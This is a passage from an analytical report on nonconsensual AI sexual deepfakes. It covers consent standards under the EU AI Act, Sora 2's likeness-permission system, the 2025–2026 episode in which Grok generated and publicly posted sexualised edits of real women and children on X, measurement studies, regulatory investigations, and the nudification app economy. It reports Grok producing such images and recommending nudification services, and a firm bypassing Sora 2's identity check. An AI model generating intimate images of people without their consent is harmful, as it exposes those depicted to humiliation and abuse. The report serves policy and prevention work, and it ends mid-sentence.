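Politicians and celebrities have to accept many pictures they dislike. If everyone could veto unwelcome portrayals, satirists could not mock a prime minister and film-makers could not dramatise a scandal. A rule based only on whether the person would object would therefore protect the powerful from criticism. De Ruiter avoids part of this problem by denying that people have full control over how others represent them.

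Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction from simulation. A cartoonist or painter interprets a subject through their own skill, even when working from a photograph, while a generator uses the person's face as raw material for a new performance. This distinction leaves room for caricature, but it seems to require a politician's permission for an obviously satirical AI video and not for an equally insulting cartoon. It is also unclear how the distinction applies to a realistic hand-painted nude, which could humiliate its subject as much as a generated one.

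Benn offers a better basis for a narrow rule by tracing the need for consent mainly to the picture's sexual character. Fame doesn't remove that need, and a politician who has agreed to scrutiny of her voting record has not agreed to appear in pornography. Benn suggests that the argument could extend to fake political speeches, but a legislator can accept it for sexual images alone, since satire of a politician's record rarely requires realistic nude images.

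A consent rule still restricts some art and fiction. A director might want a photorealistic sex scene about a real president's affair, and a satirist might argue that a sexual image is essential to the joke. Artists can usually make the same point through a novel, a cartoon or a scene with a consenting actor, without using the real person's face. Limiting the rule to realistic images of identifiable people therefore leaves most artistic expression unrestricted. A rule covering every crude drawing would be much harder to defend.

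### What the public thinks

In a 2024 study by Brigham and colleagues, 315 people in the United States considered hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. They strongly opposed others making them without consent and opposed sharing even more, especially if the images showed sexual acts. Some were more accepting of people who only looked for such material. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) note in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that opinions also varied with respondents' gender, their relationship to the creator and their views on sexual consent. The sample was small and from one country, so it shows the general pattern of opinion more reliably than the exact share of people who hold each view.

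Umbach and colleagues' ten-country survey found that respondents generally considered sexual deepfakes harmful, although public awareness of them was limited. The data predate the Grok case and the spread of simple editing tools, so awareness has probably risen since.

A survey of 1,700 people for the office of Britain's police chief scientific adviser, published in November 2025, found that 13% saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without the person's consent, and another 12% felt neutral. The question combined making with sharing, so the survey does not show how many people would accept an image that stayed private.

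These results matter for prevention, although they don't determine who is right. A service that only warns users against sharing will miss people who think making the image is harmless.

### What the European wording requires

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems and uses that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the standard: "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". The words closely follow the GDPR's definition of consent, and each rules out a common excuse:

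- *Freely given* means that the person could refuse without suffering for it. Agreement under threat from a partner does not count, and agreement that an employer makes a condition of keeping a job is doubtful.
- *Specific* means that agreeing to one use, such as a swimwear advertisement, does not cover a nude.
- *Informed* means that the person knew what the image would show and, on any sensible reading, who was likely to see it.
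- *Unambiguous* means that the person did something that clearly signalled agreement. Silence and failure to object are not enough.
- *Explicit* means that the person expressly stated their agreement, so nobody can infer it from flirtation or from earlier pictures.

Consent must be "for that generation or manipulation", so a person does not give it by posting a photograph, sending someone a nude, appearing in an adult film or agreeing to AI training. The wording need not mean a new signature for every picture. A performer could probably approve a described series of images in advance, but a general licence to make anything would be hard to count as specific or informed.

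Benn reaches a similar conclusion about terms of service, which people rarely read and often cannot realistically refuse. Benn also argues that sexual consent, unlike other kinds, cannot be given on another person's behalf. A relative can approve surgery for an unconscious patient but cannot agree to sex or sexual images for them, and a parent cannot agree to either for a child.

### Systems that ask for permission

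OpenAI built a permission system into Sora 2, the video generator it released with a social app in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, then chose whether only they, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone could use their likeness. They could see any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft, and could remove it or withdraw permission. OpenAI also blocked depictions of living public figures who had not opted in, and at first restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people. In March 2026 the company announced that it was closing the Sora app.

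The design was far better than assuming consent from a public photograph, but users approved who could use their likeness without approving each video. Someone who let friends use her likeness could see an objectionable draft only after the system had made it. That may be acceptable for a clip of her riding a dragon. For a sexual image, which OpenAI's rules did not allow, the European standard would require her to know what she was approving before anyone generated it.

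Voice-cloning services have often required little evidence of consent. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six of them in 2025 and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Users could typically tick a box claiming the right to clone the voice. Some video-avatar services require a recorded statement from the person, which is harder to fake.

The common checks establish different things:

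| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tick box | The user claims to have permission | Whether the claim is true |
| Identity document | Who the account holder probably is | Whether that person is the one in the photograph |
| Live recording matched to the photograph | The depicted person probably took part | Whether she agreed freely, and to what |
| Her approval of a described image | She probably knew what the image would show | Whether someone pressured her, or she later changed her mind |
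| Ban on sexual images of real people | No consent check is needed | Whether the service recognises every real person |

A ban is the simplest choice for a general image service, even though it also blocks consenting adults. A specialised service for adult performers has a stronger reason to invest in live recordings, approval of each kind of image and human review.

### Forged permission and coercion

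A man who wants to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph has a motive to lie about her consent. He can forge a signed form, and the technology that makes the image can also help him fake a recording of her agreeing. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it bypassed Sora 2's identity check within a day of launch. The company benefits from such findings, but the weakness is plausible because a check that relies on video has to tell real video from fake.

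A service can make consent harder to forge by contacting the depicted person directly, through an account she set up earlier, instead of accepting documents from the requester. A stranger would then have to take over her account as well as copy her face. This protects her less against a partner who knows her passwords or can unlock her phone.

Coercion is even harder to detect, because the person giving permission really is the person depicted. An abusive partner can stand out of view while the victim reads the consent statement, so a live recording shows that she was present but doesn't prove that she was free to refuse. A service could ask her again later in private, delay generation and let her cancel without notifying the requester. These steps might help some people, but a victim who lives with her abuser may never have a safe moment to say no. This is another reason for general services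 to refuse to generate any sexual images of real people.

### Changing one's mind

A performer may consent to an image and later want to withdraw that consent. The service can then stop generating images of her, delete her stored likeness and remove the images it hosts, but it cannot delete copies that customers have downloaded. A service designed to respect withdrawal would therefore limit downloads from the start and tell her which copies it can delete.

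How far a performer's withdrawal of consent should reach depends partly on what kind of right she has over her likeness. The philosopher Francesco Sturino, whose view Kirkpatrick discusses, treats a person's likeness as private property. Owners can usually sell property for good, which would suit a studio that wanted permanent rights. But a performer who sold her likeness at 19 might have no say at 40 over sexual images of herself. Treating permission as continuing consent protects her better, although studios would probably pay less for rights she could withdraw.

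### Lookalikes and the dead

Two people can have a claim over the same face. Benn gives the example of identical twins, one of whom makes pornography. The other twin may object because viewers will recognise her, while the performer can reply that only she was in front of the camera. Benn does not settle the dispute. It would be unfair to stop a performer from using her own face because she resembles an actress. But the actress has a good complaint if the seller advertises the pictures under the actress's name, or chose the performer so that people would mistake her for the actress. A service could check the request and the caption for signs of that intention.

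Lookalikes also cause errors in automatic checks. Suppose face-matching software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If a performer submits a live recording and her own photograph, the software makes one comparison, so a stranger would have only a one-in-a-million chance of passing as her. But if a service compares each new face with a block list of *N* public figures, the chance of at least one false match is:

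1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

With a list of 100,000 people, the service would wrongly block about 9.5% of unlisted people. Checking that someone has permission to use their own face is therefore much easier than recognising everyone who has not given permission. A block list also does not protect private people, because they are not on it.

The dead cannot give consent, so permission must come from what they said in life or from someone else. De Ruiter suggests asking the next of kin, who are usually best placed to judge what the person would have wanted. The Dalí Foundation authorised a museum in Florida to greet visitors with a simulated Salvador Dalí. Some people leave instructions. The actor Robin Williams restricted commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. Sora 2 initially let users depict historical figures. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at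 his estate's request and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could also opt out.

Relatives' permission is more convincing for some uses of a dead person's likeness than for others. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* discusses therapists who use deepfakes in grief counselling, where a patient may speak to a simulation of someone who has died. A family could reasonably approve that. But if nobody can consent to a sexual image on behalf of an unconscious person, it is hard to see how an heir could consent to one for a dead person, who would have had to agree while alive.

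European law is less clear. The new ban protects any identifiable "natural person", and the GDPR, which uses the same term, does not cover the dead. A fabricated image can still hurt a grieving family. Their claim is strongest soon after the death, and no one alive has a comparable claim over a nude image of someone who died as long ago as Julius Caesar.

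## Grok's image editing on X, 2025 to 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began publicly altering other people's photographs by replying to the posts with instructions for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok generated each altered picture and posted it in the same thread, without requiring the consent of the person shown.

### From the launch to the restrictions

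Grok had been part of X since December 2024, with a public account that users could address in any conversation. In August 2025 xAI added a mode for adult content to Grok's separate website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people then increased on X through December. On 28 December a post from the Grok account acknowledged sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. The next day X introduced a photo-editing feature, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

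Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the Grok account between then and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about a sexualised image of herself.

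The companies first put the responsibility on users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* points out that a statement from X's safety team focused on child sexual abuse material, although nonconsensual intimate imagery of adults is also illegal in many countries. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement for the company without mentioning the images.

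X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit therefore shut out most of the tool's previous users, but anyone willing to pay could continue.

On 14 January X went further, announcing that nobody could use the Grok account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikini pictures but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

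Some governments acted before X did. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok by 12 January. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and review how Grok worked, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A national block can keep a country's residents from using Grok, but people abroad can still use it to alter photographs of those residents.

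### Why the measurements differ

Published estimates of the share of sexual images range from 3% to 65%. They cover different dates and count different things.

| Source | Dates covered | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
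| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images showing people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Image conversations in which a user asked for NCII and Grok produced it | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. The campaign group classified a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them (65%) were sexualised, and the group applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in that period. With a sample this large, the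 sampling error is less than one percentage point.

The definition matters much more, because the group counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Such an image counted even if the person was wearing an ordinary swimsuit or had requested the image herself.

Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They classified 41% as sexual images of women and applied that share to all 4.4 million images, which gave an estimate of 1.8 million. Leaving out men probably explains about half of the gap between 41% and 65%. Bouchaud (2026) found in *Grok Unleashed* that 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women, and counting only that share would reduce 65% to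 about 53%. A stricter definition of sexual content may account for the rest.

None of these three studies measured NCII directly, because they classified pictures, and a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. Bouchaud, who wrote the first AI Forensics report on Grok, also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the chatbot. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those were under somebody else's post. Only about a quarter of the mentions asked for an image, so these percentages don't apply exactly to image requests. They do make it unlikely that most of the people shown had requested the edits themselves.

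The figures for children are less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate based its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds more error. Bouchaud manually identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size from slightly earlier dates. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes the 23,000 as CSAM, but the estimate's definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal test. Many others plainly could. Even the lower end of the range is more than twice the number of realistic AI-generated images and videos that the IWF assessed in all of 2025.

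Only AI Forensics used the same measure to compare images over time. It found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% in mid-January. The restrictions are the obvious explanation, but the people using the tool had also changed, and some may have moved to the app or the website.

### What continued after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made the most careful study of public use after January. They asked X for data through the route that EU law gives researchers, but X refused. They then set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times and recorded the roughly 20 most recent conversations each time. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected just over 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve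 the images for 50,041 of these.

Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that reads text and images, classified each conversation by whether the user had explicitly asked for NCII and whether Grok had produced it. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One person reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those leaves 1,469, or 2.94%. The wording of a request is only limited evidence about consent, since a user can lie about being the person shown, and someone who writes "her" may have her permission.

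The true share could be somewhat higher. To check the model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. The published accuracy figures suggest that it missed about one case among the 100 it had not flagged. If 1% of all unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be some 470 more cases, and the share would be about 4%. One error in 100 is too little evidence to make a firm correction or to support the researchers' view that they probably missed few cases. The pictures they could not retrieve may also include some that X had removed for breaking its rules.

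These percentages apply only to conversations in which Grok made an image. Confirmed cases were fewer than one in 1,000 of all the conversations collected, since people mostly use Grok for other things. The gap between 65% in early January and 3% in March does not measure the effect of X's restrictions, because every conversation in the Delft study took place after they were introduced, and the researchers counted only explicit requests for intimate images that succeeded, not every picture of someone in swimwear. The study does establish that NCII continued for weeks after X had announced measures to prevent it. Confirmed cases occurred throughout the period, and on the worst day they made up slightly more than 6% of image conversations.

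Fontana and colleagues found that 85.9% of the confirmed conversations targeted one person and that 80.9% of targets were feminine-presenting, a label based on appearance that was 99.5% accurate in a check. Private individuals made up 22.7% of targets, content creators 25.1% and celebrities 23.9%. These shares are much less reliable, because the model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time. The researchers call the figure for private individuals conservative, but the model may also have misclassified some content creators as private individuals.

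Users generally edited an existing photograph gradually, and three-quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change. Many of the changes would look harmless on their own.

Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 were responsible for more than one each, and together they accounted for 56% of the total. The nine most active accounted for a fifth, or about 34 cases each. X had limited the feature to subscribers by then, so these users were presumably paying customers whose accounts it could have suspended, and the charge evidently did not deter them.

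Other evidence suggests the problem lasted well beyond March. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported on such material in June. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still generating banned content.

### Making and publishing in one act

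Before Grok, someone who wanted to publish NCII had to find a tool, obtain a photograph and upload it, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere. Fontana and colleagues argue that X combined these steps into one. The photograph was often already in the thread, the tool was part of the site, and Grok posted the result as a public reply. The woman pictured might find the generated image under her own photograph, where her friends and followers could also see it.

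The scale was also new. Conger and colleagues compare the scale with that of one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals are not equivalent, because a sexual deepfake video is generally worse than a single picture of someone in a bikini. But users had to seek out that forum, whereas X showed the images to people who were there for other reasons.

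On a private service, a picture that gets past the filter reaches one user, who may or may not share it. On X, the same error publishes the picture before even the person who asked for it has seen it. A service that posts its own outputs therefore has good reason to set a stricter threshold than a private one. It could also show the user a draft first and hold doubtful cases for review, although a draft would only delay someone who intends to publish.

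Removing images after they are posted is a poor substitute for preventing them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that people could open some images through their direct URLs even after the posts were gone. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported intimate images on X either as non-consensual nudity or as copyright violations. The nudity reports led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar images succeeded quickly.

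Because users can edit an image gradually, a service should check the whole conversation before publishing the result, as Fontana and colleagues recommend. Unlike most image services, X also knows which account posted the photograph, so it could refuse to alter people in pictures from someone else's post unless that user had allowed it. This rule would not prove that the person shown had consented, and a determined user could save the picture and upload it again. But it would have blocked the simplest route, in which a stranger replies to a woman's photograph.

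People outside the company could count the images posted publicly on X, but they cannot count those made in Grok's app or on its website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. It reported suspected images of minors to the French authorities. These conversations show what users could make, but not how common such material was in private use.

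### The investigations

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the service. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, and then used test accounts to audit X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

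Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update, dated 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts could access pornography on X without a completed age check. This fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content, so the investigation still covers NCII and CSAM, which are central to the Grok case. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding but planned another update before the end of the year.

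The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January 2026, it opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a report on those risks before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

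Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats the European case as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". In her view, X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. She also questions whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools more than enforcement of its existing law. AI Forensics notes, however, that the existing law does not currently cover Grok's own website and apps. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the British Act, similarly, applies to a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography.

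French authorities widened an earlier investigation of X to include the deepfakes. By March, prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. Britain's data protection regulator and California's attorney general also opened investigations.

### The lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her on X. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued. According to their complaint, abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them to generate illegal images. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that other plaintiffs allege Grok made naked images from childhood photographs of them. Vergnolle summarises further allegations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and failed to install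 industry-standard safeguards.

In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states accuse SpaceX of misleading consumers about the safety of its products and of deliberately giving Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. X responded with a long statement about protecting children. The consumer claim may be easier to win than one about the images themselves, because the states would not have to establish whether xAI or its users made each picture.

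## Open-weight models, model-sharing sites and nudification apps

Regulators who wanted to stop Grok from making these images could go to X and xAI, which controlled the model, the app and the network where the images appeared. Many other tools for making NCII depend on a chain of separate businesses and individuals. One company releases a model, other people alter it, a website hosts the altered versions, and somebody builds an app. Advertising platforms and app stores bring in customers, and payment firms process their payments. Each business in this chain can refuse to take part, even though it may never see an image.

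### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse a request, check the finished picture and close the user's account. It can do none of these things when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer. The developer doesn't see what the user asks for, and the user can delete any filter supplied with the model. The developer also can't control later training, so other people can add a real person's likeness or restore sexual content that the developer removed.

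After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still set terms of use in the licence. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) note in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* that the terms for Stable Diffusion now prohibit making NCII. Such terms might help against a business that breaks them openly, but the developer has no way to detect a person who breaks them in private.

Open release also has benefits. Researchers can inspect and alter the weights and repeat each other's tests, and most experiments on concept removal used an open-weight model from 2022. People can edit medical or family photographs on their own computers without sending them to a company. A small firm can build a product without depending on a larger competitor's prices and rules. The privacy benefit is the hardest to separate from the danger, because the same privacy hides abuse.

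Most variants of open-weight models seem to have ordinary purposes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined 10,991 variants of Stable Diffusion on two model-sharing sites. Judging by their names, 3.7% were for sexual content and 7.3% were for depicting real people. The 3.7% figure is probably too low, because uploaders have reason to hide a sexual purpose. In a newer family of open-weight models, 29% of variants were for depicting real people.

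New models of real people became much more common in August 2024, when the newer model family came out, and uploads reached almost 2,400 in December. This is evidence against one possible defense of open release, that one more model makes little difference when capable ones already circulate. The timing doesn't prove a causal link, but better base models probably do attract more misuse. A developer could keep many of the benefits of open release by releasing a model that is bad at generating nudity, although tests of filtered open-weight models suggest that this protection is easy to undo.

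### From a base model to a paying customer

Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that contribute to NCII and group them by role.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, models, and the apps and websites that make models easy to use |
| Distribution | Social networks and dedicated websites |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores |
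| Infrastructure | Sites that host code and models, and providers of web hosting, domain names and sign-in |
| Payment | Card companies, payment services and cryptocurrencies |

Many nudification websites rely on services from mainstream companies. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 such sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 offered Google's sign-in service. Linking apps to models is harder, because nudification tools don't usually disclose which model they run. A model developer can therefore deny responsibility for an app, and outsiders have little evidence to contradict it.

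Safeguards designed for general image generators don't cover nudification tools. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) points out that keyword blocking depends on a written prompt, whereas a nudification tool may need only a photograph. Such safeguards also depend on an operator who wants to prevent abuse, but the operators of nudification tools are selling it.

### Downloadable models of real people

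Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. The tag was misleading, since one model depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 pictures to make a model. In a separate set of about 2,000 models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

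These figures don't show how much NCII the models produced, because one person may download many files and one file can generate any number of pictures. About 14.5% of the models carried the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had an explicitly sexual tag, but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had reason to avoid such tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images.

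Civitai's rule at the time applied to the example pictures on its site but not clearly to the models, so an uploader could use a clothed portrait to advertise a model whose main use was making nudes. Hugging Face required the consent of the people depicted, but it seemed to act mainly on complaints and still hosted almost 200 such models in the researchers' sample. Both sites could have done more by focusing on a few accounts, since one Civitai user had uploaded 975 models. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to break it, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM.

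In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulation, Civitai banned all models of real people. Users responded by saving more than 5,000 of the models and uploading them to Hugging Face, as Kamachee and colleagues describe. That is only about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier, so the re-uploads don't show that bans fail, though they are often treated as proof of it. The rest may survive in private collections or on other sites, where they are presumably harder for a newcomer to find. Sites could share cryptographic hashes of the files they ban, but these would miss altered or retrained models.

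### Nudification as a business

Nudification websites let people make a nude image of a classmate without installing and fine-tuning a model, which most of them would not do. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) studied 20 of these sites for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. The features ranged from undressing a person to placing her in sexual positions, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the researchers report that affiliate schemes paid up to 50% commission to people who brought in customers. Some operators also let others build new sites on their systems, so closing one site may leave the system behind it running.

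*(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026) describes how nudification services promoted themselves between August 2025 and March 2026. Patane works for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. Customers typically buy credits and spend them on images. One service claims that its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify this. Promoters placed spam documents on government and university websites to take advantage of those sites' search rankings. Grok also recommended nudification services when users asked which app had made a picture.

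### Refusing payment

In 2025, 47 American attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop serving sellers of these tools. Payment refusal is attractive because one decision by a card company can affect many sites at once. The pressure on Civitai shows that it can lead a business to change its rules when the business has many legitimate customers to lose.

A business that sells only nudification cannot comply without closing, so it looks for other ways to be paid. The sites that Gibson and colleagues studied already accepted cryptocurrency as well as cards. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that most of the nudification chatbots on one messaging service accepted that service's own currency, as did some sites. Users can buy the currency through Apple's and Google's stores and so avoid the usual payment checks. The loss of card payments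 probably still deters an unknown number of casual customers, particularly teenagers without cryptocurrency. Refusal would work better if it also covered in-app currencies.

### Banning the advertisements

Meta prohibits advertisements for nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram. It says it removed more than 340,000 of them between November and January, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*. Outsiders keep finding more. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336, of which Meta eventually removed 85.7%. Late removal has limited effect, because the advertisements reached millions of users and may already have brought in customers.

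Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group, found 332 advertisements containing CSAM that Meta had failed to detect that year. Some used photographs of real children.

Advertisers have adapted to moderation by replacing explicit claims with hints and censored pictures, and by spreading their promotion over many accounts. Patane found a network of about 45,000 accounts on X that had posted some 74,000 messages for one service in 11 months, or fewer than two each. Even if X had suspended every account after its first message, about 45,000 messages would still have appeared. But the messages were nearly identical, so X could have found them by searching for the text and the link. The most active accounts had almost no followers and drew little response, which suggests that the network was less effective than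 its size implies.

Acting against advertisers is more promising than removing their advertisements one by one, but it requires knowing who the advertisers are. Meta sued one advertiser in Hong Kong in June 2025. Bellingcat soon linked two more companies to the same group of apps in *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025).

### What a 13-year-old could download

Apple and Google both ban nudification apps from their stores. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), testers created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account at each. They ran 14 searches on each account and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned. They used AI-generated images of fictional women to check whether each app would undress the women or put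 their faces on naked bodies.

Both stores blocked the most explicit search terms, yet every account could download dozens of apps that passed the test, with a total of 135 across the accounts. Parental controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their apps. The controls required a parent to approve each download, but the parent would have seen a misleading rating. Apps that the stores later removed still worked on the test phones.

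The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals almost certainly include general-purpose apps, because the testers searched for ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor" and counted any app that could make NCII, whatever its main use. The average of about 41 million downloads per app also fits popular photo and video editors far better than specialised nudification tools. The totals therefore don't show how many people have used the apps to make NCII.

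Download totals from Tech Transparency Project's investigations can't be compared directly. In January 2026, the group found 55 nudification apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads in all. *Dangerous by Design*, a later investigation by the group, found 483 million. Such a large difference probably depends mostly on which big apps each search happened to include.

### Apps that hid their function

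In November 2026, the magazine WIRED and Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, as summarised in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026). The apps advertised features such as pet portraits, language lessons and fitness coaching. After installation, the operator's server determined whether a user saw those features or a sexual deepfake generator, so an app store reviewer could see a harmless app.

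The figure of 400 includes domains, so it isn't a count of apps in the stores. In September researchers found 27 of the apps on Google Play, with a combined total of just over 350,000 downloads. That is a tiny fraction of the billions in the Tech Transparency Project's total, which suggests that ordinary editing apps let far more people make NCII than disguised ones do. What the disguised apps offer is still worse, since some of their templates depicted sexual assault.

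Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and Apple removed 19 afterwards. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had then replaced the content.

### What store rules can achieve

Apple had tightened its rules only weeks earlier, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The rules now prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and are stricter about hidden features. For such rules to work, the stores would have to test apps again after approval, under the same conditions as ordinary customers, because a single review before publication can't catch an app that changes later.

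They would also have to look at apps that don't advertise nudification. Daffalla and colleagues used AI-generated pictures to test 155 face-swap apps and found that 70% had no technical safeguard against nude images (80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's). None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool, so a ban based on descriptions would have missed them all. The remaining apps show that safeguards are feasible, and the check is unusually simple because the user uploads a nude picture. Apple and Google could require this check in every face-swap app. It would affect legitimate users very little, but it would not stop apps that generate the body themselves.

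App stores have considerable power over companies that need them. Ding and colleagues cite a report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. But stores also take a share of what these apps earn, which gives them a reason to hesitate. Outside pressure may make them more willing to act. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Even perfect enforcement by the stores would not remove nudification websites, which anyone can open in a browser.

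### Whether abuse simply moves elsewhere

The most careful evidence on displacement comes from the closure of the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, a forum that shut down in May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" withdrew. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against sharing NCII. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what happened on three other sites.

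They needed an estimate of how much people would have posted without these events. For each site, they took sections devoted to other kinds of pornography and combined them into a weighted average that closely followed the deepfake section before the closure. The effect in any week is then:

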